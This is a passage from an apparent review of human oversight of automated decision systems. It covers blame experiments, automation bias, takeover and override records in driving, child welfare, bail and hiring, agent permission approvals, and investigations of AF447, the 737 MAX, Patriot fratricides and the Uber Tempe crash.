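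Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without reducing felt responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. The tenth video complicates this conclusion, because participants with six actions felt more responsible for the crash than those with one, although nobody could have prevented it. They may have felt more responsible because they appeared to have a choice. But they had made more avoidable mistakes in the earlier videos and may have had those crashes in mind when they answered. Comparing only people who made no earlier mistakes would help separate the two explanations.

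The safety gain also depends on the AI system removing the right options. Participants rejected all the actions in fewer than 2% of decisions, though doing so would not have resolved the situation. If a real system wrongly removed the safe action, an operator under time pressure might well choose a dangerous one that remained.

### Whom observers blame

People who read about an accident may judge the operator differently than the operator would. A 2026 conference abstract, *In the loop, out of sync*, describes two online experiments on this. Members of the public read about a hospital's AI triage system that wrongly gave a patient low priority, leading to a preventable death. They rated the responsibility of the AI system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

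In the experiment with 260 people, the nurse had one of three roles. A nurse in the loop had to authorise each decision, a nurse on the loop could intervene when necessary, and a nurse out of the loop had no control once the system was running. Participants blamed the nurse about equally in the first two roles and far less in the third, by more than 1.39 standard deviations. Ratings of the AI system barely changed.

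Observers therefore seem to pay little attention to whether a person has to approve each decision or can only veto it. A nurse who watches a whole ward's decisions and can veto any of them might get as much blame for one error as a nurse who approved that decision individually.

The other experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control. When it did not, participants blamed the IT staff and the board more, but did not blame the nurse less. The effect was modest, accounting for about 2% of the variation in ratings for the IT staff and 3% for the board. Evidence of bad design did not relieve the nurse, as one would expect if operators serve as moral crumple zones. This does not prove that the blame was misplaced, since the experiments did not vary how easily the nurse could have recognised the error.

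Working with a machine may increase a person's share of the blame. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four experiments on lending with 1,801 participants. Participants held a person about 10 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when that person's partner was an AI system rather than another human. This also happened when participants judged themselves, although people often try to deflect blame. Operators apparently do not always shift responsibility to a machine, although those in the drone experiment felt less responsible when they had no choice.

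### Failing to check, and deferring after checking

What an operator deserves blame for depends partly on how they handled the evidence. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, the operator relies on the machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, without checking accessible evidence to the contrary. In the strong form, the operator has seen the contrary evidence and relies on the machine anyway.

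The weak form closely resembles complacency. In the strong form, a drone operator would see the blanket and bags of the woman in the doorway, judge that the drone should leave her alone, and still allow the warning because the system is usually right.

Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues as evidence that the strong form exists. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 estimates, they abandoned their own assessment for the AI's. This improved 29 estimates and made 38 worse, so bad advice overturned good judgements in about 7% of all the estimates. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent.

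In another experiment they cite, by Klingbeil and colleagues, people played a game in which they decided whether to cooperate with a partner. Among participants who had judged their partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did when advice they believed came from AI encouraged it. Advice attributed to a human expert had no significant effect.

Jovchevski and colleagues regard weak automation bias as negligence, because the operator should have looked for contrary evidence. This applies only if the operator could reasonably have found and recognised that evidence, given the expertise their job requires. If an unreasonable workload made checking impossible, they do not count the error as automation bias.

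Strong automation bias is a different failing, in which the operator checks but then gives up the independent judgement that was the reason for having a person there. The researchers argue that in high-stakes decisions the system's good record does not sufficiently justify this, because the operator must answer for the particular case. They consider such an error more troubling than the same error by a machine with explicit authority to decide alone.

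Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system warrants, however confident the operator is. They are replying to the objection that an unsure operator can rationally defer to a system that is usually more accurate. In their example, a loan officer thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular income is creditworthy. The officer knows that the scoring system's data underrepresent gig workers but still accepts its high-risk rating. Deferring is unreasonable here because the officer has a specific reason to distrust the system in this case.

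The reply works well for the loan officer but less well for the pathologists. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 harmful changes as bias and the 29 helpful ones as good use of the system, but the experts may have reasoned the same way each time. Blame should depend on what someone knew about the system's weaknesses when they deferred, not only on how the decision turned out.

Institutional pressure can also lead people to defer. In one survey that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk-assessment tools were especially reliable but preferred to use them because this reduced their professional risk. They may deserve some blame for deferring, but so do institutions that make it risky to disagree with the tools.

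### Whether naming an operator closes the responsibility gap

An organisation might try to prevent a responsibility gap by naming an operator for every automated decision, so that somebody is always answerable if something goes wrong. The vignette experiments suggest that people would blame the nurse, provided the nurse had some formal role in the decision.

Naming someone as accountable may also improve their work. In research by Skitka and colleagues that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, people made fewer errors from automation bias when they were accountable for accuracy or overall performance, but not when they were accountable only for a separate tracking task. An organisation that wants operators to catch unfair decisions should therefore hold them accountable for doing so, and not just for getting through their cases.

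But naming an operator does not give that person the time, information or power to prevent an error. Chiodo and colleagues point out that arrangements with a person in the loop often fail for reasons outside that person's control, and they warn against making the person a scapegoat. Nor does the role guarantee a sense of responsibility, since the health professionals played the doctor in every round but did not feel responsible when the machine decided alone. Whether a named operator deserves blame for missing an error depends on the circumstances:

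| The operator's situation | Does the operator deserve blame? | Who else may deserve it |
|---|---|---|
| Had time to check the evidence but did not look | Yes, for negligence | Managers who knew that operators were not checking |
| Saw contrary evidence but followed the machine | Usually, for giving up their own judgement | Managers who penalised disagreement |
| Had the evidence on screen but no time to check it | Little or none | Whoever set the workload |
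| Could not have detected or prevented the error | No | Designers, and whoever decided to use the system |

Naming an operator closes the gap only in the first two situations. Philosophers disagree about how large a gap remains in the others. *In the loop, out of sync* reports that Köhler and colleagues think ordinary standards of negligence and recklessness cover most supposed gaps. Others reply that nobody can predict what a learning system will do, so nobody can justly be blamed unless the system is suitably constrained. On Köhler and colleagues' view, the negligent person may still be a board member who approved an impossible workload, and naming the nurse could draw attention away from that decision. If their opponents are right, some harms are nobody's fault, and a named operator would be unjustly blamed for them.

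An organisation could reduce both risks by also naming the people responsible for the operator's workload, information and authority to stop the system. Planting errors, as the EDPS already recommends, would help it judge whether blame is fair. If conscientious operators miss most planted errors of a certain kind, the organisation has little basis for blaming one of them for missing a real error of that kind.

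## Records of systems in everyday use

Unlike experiments, records of systems in everyday use involve decisions with real consequences, and they can cover years of work by people doing their jobs. They show fairly well how often operators intervene. It is harder to establish whether intervening helps, because an intervention usually prevents anyone from seeing what would have happened without it. For example, nobody sees what a car would have done if the driver hadn't braked, or finds out whether a defendant whom a risk score rated as safe would have come back to court if the judge hadn't jailed them.

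### Drivers who take over unprompted

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, published 16,446 clips of drivers taking over from assistance systems that steer and control speed under the driver's supervision. The clips come from 364 drivers and 99 vehicle models. Each runs from ten seconds before the assistance switched off to ten seconds after.

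These drivers are not representative of the public. Their cars carried equipment based on openpilot, open-source driving software that enthusiasts install themselves. The software drove the car in about a third of the clips and recorded the car's factory system in the rest. The researchers made some of the recordings around Tampa, Florida, and volunteers contributed the others. People who install their own driving software probably know more about its limits than the average owner, and they may intervene sooner.

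Most of the takeovers had little to do with malfunctions. In about 60% of the clips, the driver was turning, changing lanes or stopping for a traffic light or stop sign. Wang and Zhou excluded these and unclear cases, and analysed 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was staying in lane or following another car. The sorting was somewhat subjective, since a second round of labelling on 325 clips matched the first 79% of the time.

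In 65.6% of the reviewed takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the system disengaged. This is limited evidence that drivers catch problems without a warning, because the median gap between the two events was only 0.08 seconds. Pressing the brake commonly switches the assistance off, so the order of events partly reflects how the car is built. The order also does not show why the driver acted. An earlier dataset of 739 takeovers by 16 Tesla and Cadillac drivers also had no record of their reasons, according to *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024).

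Wang and Zhou judged what happened next by time to collision, which is the distance to the car ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A driver 30 metres behind a car and travelling 5 metres per second faster has a time to collision of six seconds. For 2,031 takeovers in which the gap was still closing when the assistance switched off, they compared the lowest time to collision in the five seconds before the switch-off with the lowest in the five seconds after. The later figure was lower in 78.5% of cases.

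This does not mean that taking over made these situations more dangerous. If the driver in the example does nothing for one second, the gap shrinks to 25 metres and the time to collision to five seconds. The time to collision keeps falling until the driver's deceleration relative to the car ahead exceeds the square of the closing speed divided by the gap, or about 0.8 m/s² at the start. Because braking takes time to build up, a driver who reacts sensibly to a growing danger will often record a lower time to collision afterwards. In takeovers with braking, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off. Wang and Zhou estimate that about three-quarters of the closing conflicts ended or returned to their earlier level within five seconds. They also say that their data cannot show how a conflict would have developed with the assistance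 still on.

The data offer some evidence that drivers respond to real differences in the car's behaviour. Wang and Zhou fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after taking over, then used it to predict how a person would have handled the preceding seconds. They compared 308 approaches that ended in a takeover with others in which the assistance stayed on. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead more urgently than the model predicted. However, including this difference improved predictions of takeovers only slightly, and simple measurements of recent motion improved them about as much.

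The researchers also reviewed 749 of the more dangerous takeovers by hand. In 97 of them, the car ahead was visible on video but was missing from the recorded signals, appeared in them late or did not match them. The recordings do not show which component was at fault. If the assistance system used the same signals, it could not have warned the driver, who had to notice the problem by looking at the road.

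### Professional drivers in test vehicles

California requires companies that test automated cars on its roads to report disengagements, the moments when the car leaves automated mode and a person takes control. These reports give takeover times for people whose only job is to watch the car. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, found that test drivers for Google and Mercedes-Benz took a little over 0.8 seconds on average to assume control across 652 system failures. This is much faster than the averages from simulators, but it was measured from the moment the car alerted the driver, so it excludes any time drivers would have needed to notice the failure themselves. The drivers also had formal training and instructions to take control whenever they felt it necessary. Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi extended this analysis to the California tests from 2014 to 2017 and looked for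 effects of trust and experience.

The takeover times from test vehicles and the closing-gap figures from Wang and Zhou measure different parts of the process. A test driver can put a foot on the brake within a second of an alarm and continue getting closer to the car ahead for another second or more. Neither record includes drivers who should have taken over but didn't, unless a collision resulted.

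Disengagement rates vary widely between companies. In 2014 and 2015, Google reported about 1.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles and Mercedes-Benz about 980. By 2019, the rate for Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had fallen to one per 13,182 miles in California, according to *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*. Better technology surely explains much of the improvement, but the rate can also fall because a company counts fewer events or its drivers pay less attention. Favarò, Eurich and Nader (2018), in *Autonomous vehicles’ disengagements*, called the California data fragmented and criticised the reporting rules.

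The share of disengagements that people start is uncertain. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) cites an analysis that put it at 25%. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites another that put it at 80%, with many drivers acting out of discomfort or caution.

Dixit and colleagues thought that drivers come to distrust the cars when they fail. In months when the cars disengaged themselves more often per mile, drivers also took over more often unprompted, with a correlation of 0.73. Trust may explain part of this, but road conditions may too, since a month of heavy rain or roadworks would raise both figures even if nobody's trust changed.

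### Judging takeovers afterwards

Studying the logs is one way to find out whether takeovers were necessary. Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026) did this in *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests* for a research van that ran open-source software on a 9.9-kilometre route in Germany. The van had 30 disengagements over 236 kilometres, about one every eight kilometres. For each one, an expert examined the sensor data and the software's internal state, then decided what had gone wrong and how serious it was.

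The expert judged six of the 30 interventions unnecessary. In five of them, the safety driver had stepped in as the van approached an object it had in fact detected. In the sixth, the van was approaching the stop line at a traffic light. The other interventions were better justified. For example, the software sometimes lost track of objects that were still there, and once began to accelerate towards a bus. The framework also had a category for real errors from which the van would probably have recovered anyway, so more than six of the interventions may have been avoidable.

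About four in five interventions were therefore responses to a real problem, compared with about one flag in twenty for the operator with good sensitivity in the earlier worked example. The van failed so often that a suspicion was usually correct, whereas only 1% of decisions in the worked example were faulty, so the safety driver was not necessarily better at telling good driving from bad. If a driver with the same skill and caution supervised a better car, a much higher proportion of interventions would be false alarms.

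The logs gave the expert more evidence than the driver had, so the verdicts are more accurate but a less fair test of the driver. A driver who cannot tell whether the van has detected a parked car may be right to brake. Seegert and colleagues did not interview the drivers. They suggest that the van should display its level of confidence more clearly.

Simulation can also estimate what the car would have done if the operator had not acted. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo did this for 6.1 million miles that its cars drove with trained operators in the Phoenix area in 2019. For every disengagement, engineers started the same version of the driving software from the car's position, speed and sensor data just before the operator acted, and let it continue. If the simulated car overlapped with another road user, they also simulated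 how that person would have reacted.

The simulated car touched nothing in more than 99.9% of disengagements. The remaining cases produced 29 simulated contacts, about one for every 210,000 miles. The cars also had 18 real contacts, 17 with an operator and one during a smaller amount of driving without one. On these figures, the operators prevented 29 of roughly 46 contacts, assuming that their interventions caused none of the 17. This is probably the clearest field evidence that supervising an automated car can prevent harm, although the company assessed its own vehicles using its own models of human behaviour.

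Waymo counted every exit from automated mode, and only a tiny fraction had anything to do with safety, so the 99.9% should not be read as a false-alarm rate. Google had earlier simulated only the 69 manual takeovers it had reported as necessary for safe operation, and in the simulations 13 of them (19%) ended in a collision. The definition of a takeover can evidently make a large difference to how useful operators appear.

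Waymo's method works because the unobserved outcome would have come within seconds and depends mostly on how vehicles move. Nobody can replay a refused loan or a decision to leave a child at home in the same way to see what would have happened otherwise.

### Overrides in child welfare

Staff on the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a risk score since 2016. The score draws on county records to estimate a child's long-term risk, and the call worker decides whether to send an investigator. If the worker sends nobody, the county may never learn whether the child was in danger.

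A software fault made it possible to avoid this problem. For a time, the tool calculated some scores incorrectly, and nobody told the workers which ones. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later compared the scores workers had seen with the scores the tool should have shown. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), they reported that workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. Overriding recommendations based on wrong scores seems to have reduced errors.

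The workers could do this because they had information that the tool lacked, including what the caller had just told them. They had reason to doubt a score that looked far too low for the caller's story. However, the study used the corrected score as its standard, and that score can also be wrong about a child. The result shows that workers noticed a malfunction in the tool, which is task supervision, but not whether they would notice a correctly calculated score that was unfair.

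Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues addressed fairness more directly in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). They examined four years of decisions in the same county and estimated that the investigation rates for Black and white children would have differed by 20% if the score alone had determined which cases to investigate. With the workers' decisions, the difference was 9%. In interviews, workers said they weighed the whole situation and made allowances for the tool's limitations.

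Overrides therefore reduced disparities, at least compared with relying on the score alone, which the county never did. Their effect on accuracy was less clear. A smaller gap is also not necessarily fairer, because some children whom the score would have flagged may have needed help. The county could settle this by investigating a small random sample of the calls that workers had dismissed, but that would subject innocent families to a serious intrusion in order to evaluate the workers.

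### Overrides in courts and a police station

In a 2023 working paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail decisions in which judges could override an algorithm's recommendation. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

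Their method relies on courts assigning cases to judges more or less by chance, so that strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would have jailed. Researchers use what those people did after release, along with statistical assumptions, to estimate what the defendants jailed by strict judges would have done if released.

Overrides can also increase racial disparities. Alex Albright studied Kentucky, where the law recommended release without a cash payment for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Among moderate-risk defendants, judges overrode this recommendation more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

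In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the court gave a judge a risk assessment in some cases, chosen at random, and withheld it in the rest. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues reported in 2024 that the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate. But they also found that letting the algorithm decide alone would generally have been worse. The judge apparently improved on the algorithm, unlike most of the judges in the bail study.

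Access to relevant facts that the algorithm lacks may explain much of this variation. The successful judges in the bail study seemed to make more use of such facts and to overreact less to striking ones. Hotline workers have such facts in nearly every case because they have spoken to the caller. A judge in a short hearing may have little to add to the file except the defendant's appearance, which is a poor basis for an override and a likely source of bias.

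The record from police in Durham, England, is much less detailed. In 2017 the force introduced a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers used it when deciding whether to charge someone or offer a place on a rehabilitation programme. The EDPS reports that they frequently followed the tool and treats this as a classic case of automation bias. That conclusion needs more support, because officers would also often agree with a tool that was usually right. Judging whether officers' overrides reduced or increased errors or disparities would require data on how often they overrode the tool and what the suspects did afterwards.

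### Recruiters and matching software

In the laboratory, people who received racially biased hiring recommendations mostly followed them. Records from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, seem to show the reverse for gender. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies that the company's recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, software recommended 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could examine the list and then search for more people, or skip it and search on their own. They usually contacted 15 to 25 candidates.

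Kaya and Bogers divided women's chance of selection by men's, so 1 means equal chances and a lower figure means women were less likely than men to be selected. To calculate this ratio for the software alone, they supposed that Jobindex had automatically contacted the candidates at the top of its list.

| How candidates were chosen | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.699 |
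| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who examined the list, all candidates | 0.854 |
| Candidates they took from the list | 0.791 |
| Candidates they found afterwards | 0.876 |

Recruiters who used the software produced the most balanced selections. The group they chose from the list was more balanced than the list's top candidates, and the group they added through their own searches was more balanced still. The more balanced selections were not worse matches, judging by how many candidates responded positively.

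The recruiters were probably not correcting a bias they had noticed. Jobindex had hidden names, photographs, dates of birth and gender from the search results since 2021, so recruiters could not count the women on the list, though they might guess someone's gender from a career history. Hiding these details also removed the cues that laboratory participants had used, knowingly or not, to follow a biased recommendation. Only 2.7% of the variation in gender balance came from differences between recruiters, which suggests that their personal attitudes had little influence.

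The tasks also differed. Participants in the American experiment picked three people from a fixed set of five, so a biased recommendation could shape the whole result. A Jobindex recruiter could keep a few names from the list and find the other fifteen elsewhere. When operators can search independently, the software's bias affects only part of the outcome.

The advantage of the combination over recruiters alone may not be real. Recruiters chose which vacancies to use the software on, often according to the industry and how difficult the job seemed. The software's own top candidates scored 0.710 on the vacancies where recruiters examined the list, compared with 0.699 for all vacancies, which implies a score of about 0.68 where they skipped the list. The two groups of vacancies therefore differed by about 0.03 in the software's picks alone, which could explain much of the 0.041 advantage.

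A different mix of jobs could produce such a gap, because the main comparison uses everyone in the database rather than only people qualified for each job. About 81% of the CVs in the electrician category belong to men, so recruiters searching fairly for electricians will contact mostly men. If recruiters skipped the list more often for such jobs, their selections would look less balanced for that reason alone. Jobindex could test this by hiding the list for a random sample of vacancies. The comparison between recruiters and the software is more reliable, because it also holds within the vacancies where recruiters examined the list.

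### Approving what a software agent does

Software agents that write code and run commands on a user's computer produce a record of oversight each time they ask permission. Anthropic published figures in 2026 for its coding agent, Claude Code. Users approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. They could also let it act without asking, and new users did so in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

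A 93% approval rate could come from excellent oversight or from none. Suppose 7% of the actions an agent proposes are harmful or mistaken. A user who reads everything and judges it perfectly will approve 93% of the actions and stop every bad one. A user who reads nothing and refuses 7% at random will also approve 93%, but will let through 93% of the bad actions. The approval rate depends on the agent's quality and on the user's sensitivity and response bias, and more data on approvals alone cannot separate these factors.

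A change in the approval rate is also hard to interpret. If approvals rise from 93% to 97% after an update, the agent may have improved or its users may have grown tired of the requests. The time users take to respond is somewhat more informative. Someone who approves a 200-line change within a second has not read it, but a one-minute delay doesn't show that the user read it, since they may have been doing something else.

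The figures on experienced users suggest a change in how they oversee the agent. When the agent requests permission, it waits for an answer. Once users turn the requests off, they must notice a problem while the agent is working and interrupt it themselves. More frequent interruptions are consistent with users actively watching the agent after this change. But people often interrupt to add an instruction or because they have changed their minds, and experienced users may give the agent harder work. The interruption rate also leaves out problems that nobody noticed.

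Developers could measure attention much better than these figures do. With users' consent, they could plant harmless but clearly wrong requests and count how many are refused. When a user blocks a command, they could also run it in an isolated copy of the same files to see whether it would have done any damage. This resembles Waymo's simulations but should often be easier, because developers can copy files exactly but can't copy other drivers. It would work for a command that deletes the wrong folder but be of little use for an email that treats somebody unfairly, because that harm depends on how people respond.

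## Accident and scandal investigations

Logs of ordinary use cover thousands of interventions but usually contain little detail about each one. Accident investigators spend months or years on a single event, often with recordings of the controls and the operators' conversation, so they can estimate the last moment when a takeover would have worked.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. When the speed readings disagreed, the autopilot switched off at 35,000 feet. The captain had left for a rest about ten minutes earlier, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The BEA, France's air accident investigator, recovered the flight recorders from the seabed almost two years later and published its final report in 2012.

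| Time since the autopilot switched off | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The copilot in the right seat takes control and pulls the nose up. A stall warning sounds twice, briefly |
| 11 seconds | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The speed on the left display becomes correct again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning returns and sounds for 54 seconds. The right-seat copilot selects full thrust and pulls the nose up |
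| About 1 minute | All the displayed speeds agree again |
| 92 seconds | The left-seat copilot takes control, and the other almost immediately takes it back |
| 97 seconds | The captain returns, and the stall warning soon stops |
| About 2 minutes | Recovery is barely possible |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recordings end |

A wing stalls and loses lift when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. Pilots recover by lowering the nose.

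The takeover request gave the crew no time to prepare, but at first they did not need to do much. The flight controls had switched to a mode in which the aircraft would hold roughly level flight if the pilot left the nose alone and made moderate inputs to keep the wings level. Thrust was somewhat too low to maintain speed, so the crew would eventually have had to act. But the right-seat copilot moved the stick almost from stop to stop and raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft left its safe limits in less than a minute.

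The crew had a chance to recover during that minute. The left-seat copilot saw that they were climbing and told his colleague several times to descend. The BEA judged these instructions imprecise but sufficient for the short term. About 44 seconds after the autopilot switched off, the nose had come down to about six degrees and the rolling was under control, but the right-seat copilot then pulled up again.

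The crew had little help in working out what was wrong. The screens listed consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, but no message identified the airspeed measurements as the cause. Another alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds and may have masked the stall warning. Guidance bars on the displays kept disappearing and reappearing, and they were signalling a climb when the long stall warning began.

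The stall warning also became misleading. The computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, which silenced the warning. When the copilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he responded by pulling up, which silenced it.

The BEA concluded that the crew never understood that they were stalling. Both copilots had practised stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at low altitude and when they expected them. Neither had practised flying by hand at high altitude. Bainbridge's argument that skills fade from disuse fits only partly, because their training had hardly built this skill. The BEA also found that crews in similar incidents had tended to dismiss the stall warning as false, so unusually poor piloting is unlikely to explain the accident.

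### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. Pilots could reverse the tilt with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. Pilots could also use two cutout switches to stop the motor that tilted the tail.

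Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a sensor that read 21 degrees too high, and crashed about 11 minutes later, killing all 189 people on board. According to KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, neither the flight manual nor the crew's training mentioned MCAS.

The captain's control column began shaking at takeoff to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes. The captain called for the unreliable airspeed checklist, and the first officer took more than a minute to find it. Meanwhile, air traffic controllers kept giving them new headings. Nobody identified the tail as the problem, although MCAS pushed the nose down 21 times in just over five minutes. Each time, the captain brought it back up, usually by holding the switch for three to nine seconds.

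Sixty-six seconds before the recording ended, the captain asked the first officer to take over. KNKT's timeline includes no explanation of what the captain had been doing with the switch. Over the next minute, the system moved the tail to push the nose down for about 23 seconds in total, and the first officer countered it for about ten. He pulled on the column with up to 93 pounds of force. He said the aircraft was flying down, and the captain, who was talking to a controller, answered that it was OK. Ten seconds later the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute.

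A successful takeover was therefore possible until very late. The captain had kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet without understanding the fault, and the cutout switches would have stopped MCAS. A different crew had used them the day before, when the same aircraft had the same fault, and had flown on to Jakarta, adjusting the tail by hand. But their report did not mention the shaking column or the switches, so neither the engineers nor the next crew learned of the solution.

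According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the tail, correct it immediately and follow the procedure they had memorised. The NTSB noted that federal guidance allowed such assumptions. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the tail movement but not the faulty sensor, so the test pilots did not face a shaking control column or conflicting displays. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots.

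KNKT found other gaps in the tests. Boeing had simulated a tail movement of only 0.6 degrees, although MCAS could command 2.5 degrees at low speed. Its engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations but considered them no worse than a single activation because they assumed pilots would correct each one.

In the second crash, on 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 went down shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. By then, unlike before the first crash, Boeing had told airlines about MCAS. The NTSB points out that all 737 MAX operators had received the information four months earlier. The US Federal Aviation Administration had also instructed pilots, in an emergency directive, to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight.

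The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches after the second nose-down movement and then apparently used them to stop the motor. But this left the tail tilted, so the pilots had to keep pulling hard to hold the nose up. The flight data show two brief electrical adjustments about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests somebody had turned the motor back on. MCAS acted again five seconds later, and the aircraft went into a dive.

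The official conclusions on this crash partly conflict. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reports that Ethiopia's investigators, in their final report of December 2022, named the repeated nose-down commands as the probable cause. The NTSB accepts that faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS, but says an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane. It also called the Ethiopian finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading. The information that reached these pilots matters more for judging their takeover than the information Boeing sent to their airline.

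### Patriot missiles in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. A Patriot battery tracks objects by radar, classifies them, and can fire automatically or wait for its crew to act. Its main targets were ballistic missiles, which leave the crew very little time to decide.

On the night of 22–23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. The system sent a radio challenge that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew fired in self-defence.

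The battery's crew had few other ways to check. Their communications equipment was still in transit, so they lacked headquarters' wider picture of the airspace. They had not loaded the codes for one of the identification modes, and the Tornado's own transponder had probably failed. The criteria for classifying an object as an anti-radiation missile were also very broad, because they covered weapons from around the world and not just those Iraq was likely to have.

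The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew could have taken over successfully at any time before launch, just by delaying. But their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it had focused on recognising threats rather than false alarms.

On 2 April 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the operators had kept their launchers on standby as a precaution. When the system reported a missile, a commander ordered them to bring the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the system was in automatic mode, so the order removed the last barrier to firing, and it launched.

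A US Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that the Patriot missile system's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the 2003 Iraq war, which had nine ballistic missile attacks and about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties. If the system had misclassified one sortie in a thousand as a missile, it would have raised about 41 false alarms and at most nine correct ones, so more than four in five alarms would have been false. An operator who knew this would have had good reason to doubt an alarm, but Patriot operators had learned to trust the software. The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

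### The Uber test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was 9:58 p.m., the road was lit, and the car was travelling at about 45 mph with one operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB's final report gives this sequence:

| Time before impact | The car | The operator |
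|---|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Driving itself | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a cyclist | Looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Determines that a collision is imminent and relies on the operator to act | Looking down |
| About 1 second | Does not brake for the emergency | Looks up |
| 0.02 seconds | Travelling at about 39 mph | Begins to steer left |

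Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking could only reduce the force of a collision, not prevent it. Uber had also deactivated Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its system was driving. The operator was therefore the only protection left, and she had at most 1.2 seconds to take over. Few drivers in the simulator experiments could do so that fast, even when they expected a request.

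An attentive operator would not have needed the system's help to stop in time. A car travelling at 45 mph and braking at 7 m/s² needs about 29 metres to stop, which it would cover in 1.4 seconds at full speed. If the driver takes another 1.5 seconds to react, they have to notice the pedestrian about three seconds before impact. The operator was looking down the whole time she could still have stopped. The NTSB also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

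According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that the operator failed to monitor the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also found that Uber had contributed by failing to adequately assess risks, supervise its operators or address their complacency. The company had cut the crew from two people to one and rarely checked its video recordings of operators' behaviour. After the crash, it brought back the second operator, began monitoring attention in real time and made Volvo's safety systems available again.

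The case only partly fits the description of a moral crumple zone, though it is sometimes treated as one. The operator had real control over the outcome and gave it up to watch television. But Uber had created a job in which inattention was predictable and removed the protections that could have compensated for it.

### Driver assistance in 2025 and 2026

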